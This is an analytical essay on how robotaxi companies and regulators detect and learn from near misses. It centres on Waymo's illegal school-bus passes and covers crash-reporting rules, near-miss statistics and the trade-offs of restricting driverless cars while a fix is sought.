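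Engineers can search their logs for violations, but the search will miss one if the car never detected a bus's lights. They can also pay people to watch the video, though people miss things too. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 clips of cars under supervised automation doing something abnormal without crashing, such as weaving or braking late for an obstacle. They also showed driving clips to more than 400 people recruited online. Although these people only had to watch, about two-thirds failed to recognize the danger before the incident happened.

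A manufacturer can take weeks to learn of a fatal crash. Consumer Reports (2026), citing the NTSB, describes two fatal crashes involving Fords with BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia after a month, when investigators contacted the company. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the collection to report crashes. A robotaxi company should learn of crashes much sooner, since it owns the cars and has to retrieve wrecked ones. But that would not alert it when a car breaks the law and returns undamaged.

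A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each occurrence of a failure injures somebody with probability *q*, and that somebody always notices an injury. If the occurrence is harmless, somebody notices it with probability *d*. The chance that the first occurrence anybody notices is an injury is then

*q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

If a failure injures somebody one time in fifty and the company notices every harmless occurrence, there is a 2% chance that the company first learns of the failure from an injury. If it notices one harmless occurrence in ten, the chance is 17%, and if it notices one in a hundred, the chance is 67%. The failure is equally dangerous in all three cases, so Themafia's prediction comes closer to the truth only because the company notices fewer harmless occurrences.

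### What companies have to report

The main federal reporting rule in the US is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes, meaning physical impacts that cause or allegedly cause damage, injury or death. A crash can count even if the company's own car touches nothing, for example if the car brakes suddenly and somebody alleges that this made another vehicle hit a wall.

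A company has five days to report a crash involving its driverless car if somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing. It must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if its car struck something or was the only vehicle involved. Penalties for not reporting can reach $27,874 a day for each violation. But if a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus and misses a child by inches, the company does not have to report it under this order.

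NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice dated 26 May, answers fourteen comments on renewing the order and leaves it unchanged. NHTSA declined to add near misses because that "would increase the reporting burden".

Reporting every harmless incident individually could take a great deal of time. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year on vehicles with automated driving systems and allows two hours for each. If Waymo's cars braked hard 4,000 times a week, as in the earlier invented example, reporting each stop at the same rate would take 416,000 hours a year. That is more than 20 times NHTSA's estimate for everything the industry files under the order. But hard stops don't each need a separate narrative. A computer could produce a monthly table of counts, and people could write longer accounts of a few kinds of event, such as passing a stopped school bus.

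NHTSA says it also relies on media reports and consumer complaints, and it investigated the Atlanta incident even though there was no crash. But the complaints come through a form called a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, and a robotaxi's owner is usually the company that NHTSA would be investigating.

Companies must report crashes of which they have "notice". Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer able to monitor its vehicles should also have a duty to find crashes. NHTSA replied that "notice" already includes information from any source. That is true, but it doesn't require a company to look for crashes it hasn't heard about.

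The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation. The agency also needs clearance under US paperwork law to collect the reports. Its last clearance began in March 2023 and lasted three years, so in May 2026 NHTSA was asking the White House budget office for a new one.

California now collects some incident data that NHTSA does not. Police there can send a company a notice when its driverless car commits a moving violation, even without a crash, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. The rules take effect on 1 July 2026, according to Geo News' *California will 'ticket' self-driving cars* (2026). A company that receives a notice must send details to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 in more serious cases, as Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled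 Over?* (2026) reports. Before the change, an officer in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket.

The same rules require companies to report hard braking and immobilized cars. Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations would let the department act on patterns. The notices still depend on the police finding out about a violation, so failures that go unnoticed don't lead to one.

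The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is broader, but most of its provisions are not yet in operation. If a self-driving car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the Act treats it as a "traffic infraction", even if there is no crash, and regulators can take action against the company responsible. The Act also requires the government to monitor how the cars perform and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government has planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then.

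A draft UN regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service, report serious events quickly and cover less serious ones in periodic reports. The guidelines behind it class an emergency manoeuvre that prevented a collision as a less serious event, so regulators could learn from the periodic reports about near misses that caused no damage. Countries were due to vote on the draft in June 2026. A new UN regulation normally takes at least six months after a vote to come into force, and the US does not take part in the agreement under which many countries apply such regulations.

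| Rule | Does it capture an illegal bus pass without a collision? | Is it in force? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA's standing order | No | Since June 2025 |
| California's notices | Yes, if the police find out | Since July 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes, as a traffic infraction | Mostly not, with the full scheme planned for 2027 |
| Draft UN regulation | Perhaps, if somebody had to brake or swerve | Not before the end of 2026 at the earliest |

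Only the first of these applies in Austin or Atlanta.

### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that harmless incidents warn of worse ones is much older than driverless cars. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, set it out in *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated from insurance and factory records that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers have drawn these numbers as a triangle ever since. The triangle is appealing because it suggests that a company can prevent the one accident at the top by reducing the 300 at the bottom.

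Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's records have not survived. But the more serious criticism is that people apply it to accidents with different causes. Better gloves could prevent most of a factory's cut fingers without making its boiler any less likely to explode.

BP made roughly this mistake. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Two years later, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported that BP had wrongly taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refinery processes were safe. Slips and falls had become rarer, but they had little to do with the risk of overfilling a tower with petrol.

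Failures of automated driving vary just as much. Only one of the 109 Waymo crashes in NHTSA's closed investigation injured anybody, but three of Cruise's five reported collisions with pedestrians did. A single ratio calculated from both groups would describe neither. If Waymo's cars hit half as many chains, the total number of crashes would fall, but pedestrians would be no safer.

Heinrich himself was describing accidents of the same kind. His idea makes much more sense for a single failure mode than for everything that goes wrong in a fleet.

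### Measuring how close it was

A count of harmless incidents does not show whether a car missed a child by an inch or by the width of a street. Road engineers have been trying to find a better measure since the 1960s, when researchers at General Motors began counting "traffic conflicts", in which a driver had to brake or swerve to avoid someone.

The most familiar measure is time to collision, which is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. When one car is catching up with another, this is simply

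gap ÷ closing speed.

If a car is 15 metres behind another and going 10 metres a second faster, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. Two cars side by side at the same speed have an infinite time to collision, even if they are almost touching.

Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, covers some of the cases that time to collision misses. In the worst case Austin ISD described, a student had just crossed in front of a Waymo car when it drove on through a crosswalk and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped. The time to collision may never have been short, because the student was already leaving the car's path, but the post-encroachment time could have been only a second or two.

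Passing a stopped bus when nobody is nearby is a violation but not a near miss. Neither measure registers it, and a company that logged only conflicts would overlook it.

Engineers can also try to estimate how often close calls will turn into collisions, without waiting for a collision. They borrow a method called extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from a few decades of river levels. For a junction, they take the shortest time to collision on each day and put a minus sign in front of it, so that larger numbers mean closer calls and zero means a collision. Under fairly general conditions, the most extreme values from many equal periods follow a single family of curves. The chance that a day's value stays below *x* is approximately

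*G*(*x*) = exp{−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ is roughly where the daily values cluster, σ is how widely they spread, and ξ is how slowly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(*x* − μ)/σ]}. The engineers fit these numbers to the days they have recorded, and the chance of a collision on a given day is 1 − *G*(0).

Suppose that the closest call on a typical day comes within about two seconds of a collision, so μ is −2, and that σ is 0.3. The answer then depends heavily on ξ:

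| ξ | Chance of a collision on one day | Average wait for a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.15 | None | For ever |
| −0.1 | 1 in 59,000 | 162 years |
| 0 | 1 in 786 | About two years |
| 0.1 | 1 in 166 | Five and a half months |

These curves look similar on ordinary days and differ mostly where there are no data, so three months of observations could easily be too few to distinguish them.

Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, applied the method to movements that automated vehicles had recorded at 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They treated each vehicle as a rectangle, because treating vehicles as points or circles gives the wrong gap when they meet at an angle, and they included close approaches to kerbs and medians. Their model scored between 0.75 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they define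 crash risk as the chance that the time to collision falls below a chosen threshold. The model may be useful for forecasting very close approaches, but this score does not establish that it forecasts collisions.

Extreme value theory also assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a close call. This is reasonable for a driver who follows too closely, since the gaps vary from day to day and a crash happens when one shrinks to nothing. It is much less reasonable for a car that sometimes fails to see people. If the software overlooks a pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters and leaves a generous gap the rest of the time, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 recorded encounters will include no overlooked pedestrian, in which case the collision risk estimated from a curve fitted to them would be close to zero.

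### Do close calls predict crashes?

An early test of extreme value theory on real roads gave mixed results. In 2006, Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko used it to estimate how often vehicles would collide at right angles at 12 junctions with traffic lights, and compared the estimates with crash records. At seven junctions, the estimate fell within the range that the records supported. The estimates were imprecise because the researchers watched each junction only briefly. They calculated that three to six weeks of observation would give about as much precision as four years of crash records. This would save years of data collection if the method could also give accurate estimates at the other five junctions.

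The best-known evidence on near misses comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. Researchers at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors and recorded ordinary people driving them roughly two million miles over about a year. They found 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, in which somebody had to brake or steer sharply to avoid a collision.

Feng Guo and colleagues analyzed these events in 2010 to find out whether near-crashes could stand in for crashes. They found no evidence that the two had different causes, and their frequencies were strongly related. Adding near-crashes also made estimates more precise. Going from 69 crashes to 830 total events reduces the margin of error from random variation in a rate from about 24% either way to about 7%.

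When the researchers combined near-crashes with crashes, their estimates of how much a risky behaviour increased the danger were more precise, but consistently lower than estimates from crashes alone. So near-crashes helped them identify the right behaviours but led them to underestimate the danger.

This is good evidence for jefftk's side, but it is about minor crashes. Most of the 69 were so slight that nobody called the police. Ronald Knipling, who researched truck safety, has argued that safety researchers should not treat recorded events of this kind as representative of serious crashes. The definition of a near-crash also leaves out cases where a driver never sees the danger, so doesn't swerve, and avoids a crash by luck.

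Most research on automated vehicles has not yet tested whether harmless incidents predict injuries. Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025), in *SAVeD*, complain that official American datasets contain only crashes, and so miss errors such as failing to recognize a school bus. They searched more than 300,000 social media videos of cars with driver assistance and kept 2,119, of which 1,040 show collisions, 602 near misses and 477 other errors that a human driver corrected.

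That is nearly two collisions for every near miss, the reverse of Heinrich's triangle, probably because people are more eager to upload a crash than a near miss. These numbers are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often near misses lead to collisions. Many of the near misses are also successes for the software, which steered or braked to avoid a danger someone else had caused.

Xiang and colleagues call their non-crash events precursors of more severe accidents. Some of these events may be, but a collection of clips without crashes cannot show that.

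A robotaxi company could run a far better test. It could calculate how often its cars brake hard for pedestrians in each neighbourhood over six months, then check whether the neighbourhoods with the most hard braking have the most pedestrian collisions over the next six. It would have to choose the measure beforehand, because if it tried fifty, at least one would probably match the collisions by chance. A single company may also have too few pedestrian collisions to get a clear answer, in which case several would have to pool their data.

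Software updates make it harder to test whether hard braking predicts injuries, a problem with no close equivalent among human drivers. A person who brakes hard has often reacted late. But if a company changes its software to brake hard for less certain hazards, its cars will log more hard braking and may hit fewer people. Counting every hard stop as a small accident would then make a safer version look more dangerous. The company would need to compare neighbourhoods under the same software, or count only the stops that a better driver would not have needed.

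### What 24 lucky passes show

By the school district's count, Waymo's cars illegally passed Austin school buses 24 times without hitting anyone. If the passes were independent and each had the same chance *p* of injuring someone, the chance that all 24 would be harmless is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This equals 5% when *p* is 11.7%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of injury was below about 12% per pass.

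This is a very weak conclusion, because even if one pass in ten injured a child, a company would have an 8% chance of a record as clean as Waymo's. To show that fewer than one pass in 1,000 injures a child, it would need about 3,000 harmless passes, and nobody wants that many to happen.

Many of the 24 may not be relevant. If no child was near the road in 18 of them (an invented number), we could learn almost nothing from those 18 about what the car does when a child is there. The other six would show only that the chance of injury in such cases was below 39%. We know that a student was still in the road in at least one of the 24.

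Data on human drivers are better evidence that the real chance is far below 12%. Blad cites an estimate that human drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Even if 4,200 of those passes injured a child, which is probably a large overestimate, the chance per pass would be one in 10,000.

This may not apply to Waymo. A robotaxi may be less dangerous as it passes, because it can detect a child and brake without being distracted. Or it may be more dangerous, because if its software hasn't recognized a stopped school bus, it may not predict that a child could run out from in front of it. Engineers could test this by replaying each of the 24 passes in simulation, with a child added at different places and moments, and counting how often the car hits the child.

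### Failures that give little warning

A failure that usually injures somebody cannot produce many harmless incidents before the first injury. If each occurrence injures somebody with probability *q*, the average number of harmless occurrences before the first injury is (1 − *q*)/*q*. The last column below uses the earlier formula and assumes the company notices one in ten harmless occurrences.

| Chance that an occurrence injures somebody | Average number of harmless occurrences first | Chance that the company first learns of it from an injury |
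| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 91% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.1 | 99% |

The harmless incidents in a company's log therefore come mostly from failures that rarely hurt anybody. Suppose a car has two failure modes, and each has occurred 20 times. The first injures somebody in 1% of cases and the second in 90%. The log will contain about 20 harmless incidents from the first and two from the second. An engineer who worked through these incidents in order of frequency would start with the less dangerous failure.

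Ranking incidents by how bad they could have been will help engineers prevent injuries, but only if the dangerous failures appear in the log. Engineers could study thousands of scraped bumpers and still not discover a fleet's most dangerous fault until someone is hurt.

A software error can occur far more often than the injuries it causes. A car may lose track of a pedestrian for half a second every day, but the lapse matters only when the pedestrian is about to step in front of the car. Engineers can look for such errors by reprocessing each day's recordings, including those in which pedestrians crossed safely.

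### When a near miss looks like a success

A company can notice an incident, record it accurately and still draw the wrong lesson. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked people to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everybody read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People rated the manager whose mission was saved by luck about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and more highly than the one whose mission failed.

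In another of their experiments, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had already come through storms undamaged felt the risk was smaller and were more willing to drive on.

The effect depends on how somebody describes the event. In a later study of hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people became complacent if they heard only that an earlier storm had done no damage, but more careful if they heard how close it had come to doing damage. Waymo's explanation that its car in Atlanta had kept a safe distance from the children may be accurate, but it is the sort of description that makes people less careful.

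Organizations seem to behave in a similar way. In a study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found that safety improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. It did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of danger. Confidential pilot reports and automatic checks of flight data ought to be most useful for this second kind of near miss.

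A recent example is the collision over Washington on 29 January 2025. An American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport when an Army helicopter flew into its path over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The existing data already contained warnings. That March, the NTSB reported that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. In 85 cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

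In many of these encounters, the pilots may have broken no rules. The helicopter route ran so close to the approach to one runway that a helicopter at its maximum permitted height could pass about 75 feet below a landing plane. A program that checked only for rule violations could have missed these encounters.

The 85 closest encounters do not show that the route is safe. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 43% chance that none of them would. At that rate, with about two such encounters a month, the next collision would be only four years away on average.

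Aviation is MindSpunk's example of an industry that learns, but in this case the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had records of thousands of harmless incidents and did not move the helicopter route until people had died in a crash. The NTSB's final report in 2026 listed among the causes the FAA's failure to review its helicopter routes and the data it already held.

One way to avoid this is to set a limit on close calls before people get used to them. The FAA could have required a review of any route on which a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically more than once in a month. The Washington route averaged two such close calls a month, so it would probably have triggered a review within the first few weeks. A robotaxi company could set the same kind of limit for illegal school bus passes and have someone outside the company count them.

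## Whether to keep driving while a fix is sought

Once a company knows that its cars pass stopped school buses, it has to decide what the cars should do until it has a working fix. They could keep driving as before, avoid school buses or stop driving altogether. The choice depends partly on how likely someone is to get hurt before the fix is ready.

### A race between the repair and the first injury

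Suppose that a failure happens *k* times a week, that each occurrence injures somebody with probability *p*, and that a working repair takes *T* weeks. The company should then expect *kpT* injuries in the meantime. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one injury is very nearly

1 − exp(−*kpT*).

At Austin's rate of 1.5 illegal passes a week, a repair that took ten weeks would allow 15 passes. If one pass in 500 injures a child, the chance of at least one injury in that time would be 3%. With 15 passes a week and a 50-week repair, there would be 750 passes, and the chance would rise to 78% even with the same risk per pass.

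The one in 500 figure is an assumption, and probably pessimistic. At one in 10,000, which already looks high for human drivers, the two chances fall to 0.15% and 7%. Waymo also has an argument for a low figure. Its recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, describe the sensors meant to detect and avoid people as having "remained fully functional" while the cars drove past. Working sensors would help a child who was already in view, but would do less for one who stepped out from in front of the bus.

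Fifteen passes a week is fairly plausible. Austin had about a fifteenth of Waymo's fleet, so if the cars did as badly everywhere as they did there, they made about 23 illegal passes a week. This estimate is crude because some cities have far fewer school buses than others.

A company can also use the formula to set a deadline for the repair. To keep the chance of an injury below 1%, it must keep *kpT* below about 0.01. With 1.5 passes a week and one injury per 500 passes, it has a little over three weeks to finish the repair. With 15 passes a week, it has about two days. If only one pass in 10,000 injures somebody, it has 67 weeks at the lower rate of passes and nearly seven at the higher. A company that doesn't know *p* therefore can't know how long it can take.

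Fleet growth makes long delays worse. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, even though the crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). If a fleet starts with 1.5 illegal passes a week and doubles in size every six months, it will make about 169 in a year, compared with 78 if it doesn't grow. If one pass in 500 causes an injury, that growth raises the chance of an injury during the year from 14% to 29%. Over ten weeks, the same growth adds only about 15% to the number of passes.

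Failed repairs lengthen *T*. If each attempt takes ten weeks and has an even chance of working, the average wait is 20 weeks, and the 3% chance in the first example rises to nearly 6%. Waymo finished installing its school bus update eight weeks after the first known incident in Atlanta, but it says only that the citations stopped in March 2026. If the problem is now fixed, *T* was probably closer to six months.

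An interim restriction reduces *k* immediately, before anyone understands the fault. If keeping the cars off the road during bus hours prevented 95% of the passes, the 3% chance would fall to 0.15% and the 78% chance to 7%. The restriction would also make a failed repair less dangerous, provided the company kept it until there was good evidence that the repair worked. Waymo lifted its freeway restriction in June, and by autumn its cars were driving into closed lanes again.

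### Austin asks Waymo to stop

In a letter of 20 November 2025, Austin ISD asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and gave the company until the end of that day to agree. The restriction would last until Waymo had made deeper changes to its software and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Atlanta's school district also asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school, according to Education Week (2026).

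Waymo refused Austin's request. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The company said publicly that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, and had improved around school buses since the November update. It also pointed out that the problem had injured nobody, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

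Waymo does not seem to have published a risk assessment, so outsiders can't tell what it assumed about *k*, *p* or *T*. If it expected the November update to end the problem within days, it had a reasonable case for keeping the cars on the road. That case was much weaker by January, when the cars were still passing buses.

The district's demand was also flawed, because nobody can guarantee that a car will never pass a stopped bus, no matter how many it has waited for. The district could instead have asked for 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without an illegal pass, which would at least show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

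Cars that avoid school buses collect no evidence about them, but cars with safety drivers can. If 20 such cars followed bus routes and each met ten stopped buses a day, they would record 3,000 encounters in 15 school days. The engineers would have to count every time a driver intervened to prevent a pass. Waymo is doing something similar on freeways, where it has suspended driverless rides but continues testing with specialists behind the wheel, as Kelety reports.

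### Careful in each situation, or safer overall?

Koopman argues that Waymo was answering the wrong question, because a robotaxi should be at least as safe in each specific situation as a careful and competent human driver. If it isn't, he says, the company should exclude that situation from the car's operational design domain (ODD) until it has a fix. A good record elsewhere doesn't excuse unsafe driving there, just as a human driver can't contest a ticket for illegally passing a school bus by saying he has done it dozens of times without hitting a child.

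Waymo could put stopped school buses outside the ODD without taking its whole fleet off the road. Koopman suggests the cars could avoid bus routes and scheduled stops at the relevant times, or treat every stationary school bus as if children were getting on or off. Since 2016, Austin's school district has had an app that tracks its buses. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in cars that worked near school buses. A car that still met a stopped bus would need to shut down safely.

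These measures are imperfect. Buses run late, and a car that waits behind every stationary school bus will eventually get stuck behind a parked one, though a remote worker can then help the car without having to rush.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks who should decide whether cars keep driving while a company looks for a fix, and whether people outside the company should have a say. He proposes that states adopt something like the points on a human driving licence, so that repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop driving, either entirely or in the situation where they occur. A commenter on the post supported the investigation but objected to Koopman's framing of the debate. The commenter argued that almost everybody commits ten or more moving violations a day, and that cars that are much safer overall may be worth having even if they do worse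 in a few rare situations.

Koopman applies his standard to clear-cut situations that a reasonable driver would have well under control, and few are more clear-cut than a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. The standard would be impossible to meet if it covered every specific situation, because there are endless situations and some careful driver will always handle one of them better than the car does. A regulator that insisted on proof for all of them would never let anybody start.

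A city that must either accept the cars with their faults or do without them faces a real trade-off, but Austin could also keep the cars and keep them away from school buses. Waymo's overall record can show that a city is better off with its cars, but it is little help in deciding whether they should drive near school buses this month. Waymo states that its comparison with human drivers is not intended to establish a reasonable level of safety, and that it judges this in a separate review before releasing software.

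### What Waymo's injury figures show

The overall record still matters, because restricting driverless cars may put human drivers in their place. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026. The counts below are approximate, and the human column estimates how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
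| --- | --- | --- |
| Anybody injured | 183 | 1,024 |
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 |

Waymo counts the crashes it has reported to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Because police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, it also raises the human figure for crashes with any injury. Without that adjustment, the reduction in these crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

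Waymo's employees did most of this work, which is a reason for caution. But they published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and anybody can download the data and repeat the calculation. In September, Waymo called the evidence "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is an estimate of crashes avoided, assuming one injured person in each.

The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. Even if the estimate of 58 crashes for human drivers is exactly right, random variation means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. In Austin, Waymo had no such crashes in 21 million miles, which by the rule of three suggests a rate below 0.14 per million miles. That limit is only slightly below the human rate of 0.17, so Austin alone is weak evidence of a large reduction.

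Some outside evidence supports Waymo's claim. A journalist for Understanding AI read Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in 24 more someone ran into it in some other way. But the journalist had to rely mostly on Waymo's descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ (2026)* compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, without using mileage. Its results point the same way as Waymo's studies, but they can't show how much safer the cars are.

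Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Koopman's objection to counting miles driven on older software applies here too. Waymo replies that safety researchers often pool data across software versions, and even across manufacturers, because smaller samples would give less certain results.

The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its software in simulation with an attentive, sober driver. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems (2024)* used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco for comparison, but its data included only about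 a million driverless miles reported by Waymo.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. In October 2025, a Waymo car that wasn't yet qualified for freeways took a wrong route onto US 101 and stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. Waymo has a fair reason for excluding such crashes, since police records also omit vehicles that nothing touched, but the comparison therefore misses some of the harm done by a car that stops in a bad place. An illegal pass of a school bus doesn't appear in the comparison unless the car hits something.

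These objections make the size of the benefit uncertain, especially for serious injuries. But the problems they raise would have to be much larger than they look to account for the entire 82% reduction in injury crashes.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries.

People have died in crashes that involved Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo car and died after another vehicle struck him. The Waymo cars do not appear to have caused either crash. There may have been other deaths since.

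At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. Two is much too close to three for us to conclude anything from the difference, and the comparison itself is doubtful because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. If the true average over that distance were six deaths, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer.

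Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are transparent about safety. She may be right about a death nobody could have foreseen, but people would probably be much less forgiving if a car killed a child beside a school bus after the school district had asked the company to keep away.

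### The child in Santa Monica

The collision with a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 raises the same disagreement, though it did not involve a school bus. The Waymo car was within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

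Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary account. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo argues that a human driver would have done worse. It estimates that a person would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour instead of less than 6 (bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США* gives the speeds in kilometres). The estimate may well be right for a person driving at the same speed, because software reacts faster.

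NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving more cautiously, including whether it kept to the speed limit. On Waymo's figures, the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before it hit the girl. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, just under 16². So if the car had been going slightly under 16 miles an hour and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her.

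Even if Waymo is right that its car reacted faster than a typical driver would have, a careful driver might still have avoided the collision by approaching at 12 mph. Investigators can't determine that from an average over all human drivers, so they have to look at the street outside that school.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case against delay in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared allowing the sale of automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They made this comparison under many assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve.

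Starting earlier saved more lives over about 15 years in nearly all the conditions considered, and over the longer term it did at least as well as waiting in all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* puts the potential saving at hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, and in some of the longer-term cases starting earlier saved more than half a million. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the finding that even the short-term savings could be significant.

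About 35,200 people died on American roads in the year before the debate that prompted the report. If cars that were 10% safer had done all the driving, they would have saved about 3,500 lives a year, or 106,000 over 30 years. Most of the larger savings must therefore come from cars that become far more than 10% safer while they are in use.

Waymo cites this research to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology. The research is a strong argument against keeping all robotaxis off the road until nobody can find a fault in them, but a poor one against a ten-week restriction near school buses in one city. That restriction would hardly slow the technology down and might protect it, because one terrible failure can lead to far more lost miles of driving. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash in which its car dragged a woman, and General Motors later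 gave up on robotaxis altogether.

The RAND comparison also adds up deaths without regard to who dies. If a policy saves ten drunk drivers and kills one child getting off a bus, it counts as nine fewer deaths. Many people would accept that if there were no alternative, but they would be right to object if the company could have saved the child too by sending its cars down another street.

### How much a restriction gives up

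Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of how many serious-injury crashes different restrictions would add. Waymo estimates that its cars, driving just over four million miles a week, prevent about one such crash every eight days. The table assumes that each restriction lasts ten weeks and that average human drivers would drive every lost mile. It also assumes that Austin's cars drive 200,000 miles a week, 30% of them during bus hours.

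| What stops for ten weeks | Miles lost | Extra crashes with any injury | Extra crashes with a serious injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Waymo cars | 40 million | 124 | 8 |
| All Waymo cars in Austin | 2 million | 5 | 0.3 |
| Austin's cars during bus hours | 600,000 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Driving past any stationary school bus | Very few | Close to none | Close to none |

In the first race example, Austin's illegal passes would cause an average of 0.03 injuries in ten weeks. Stopping every Waymo car in the country to prevent that would be absurd. Even with 23 illegal passes a week nationwide, the average would be about 0.5 injuries, while a total stop would lead to eight serious ones. A total stop would still do more harm even if Waymo were exaggerating its benefit tenfold.

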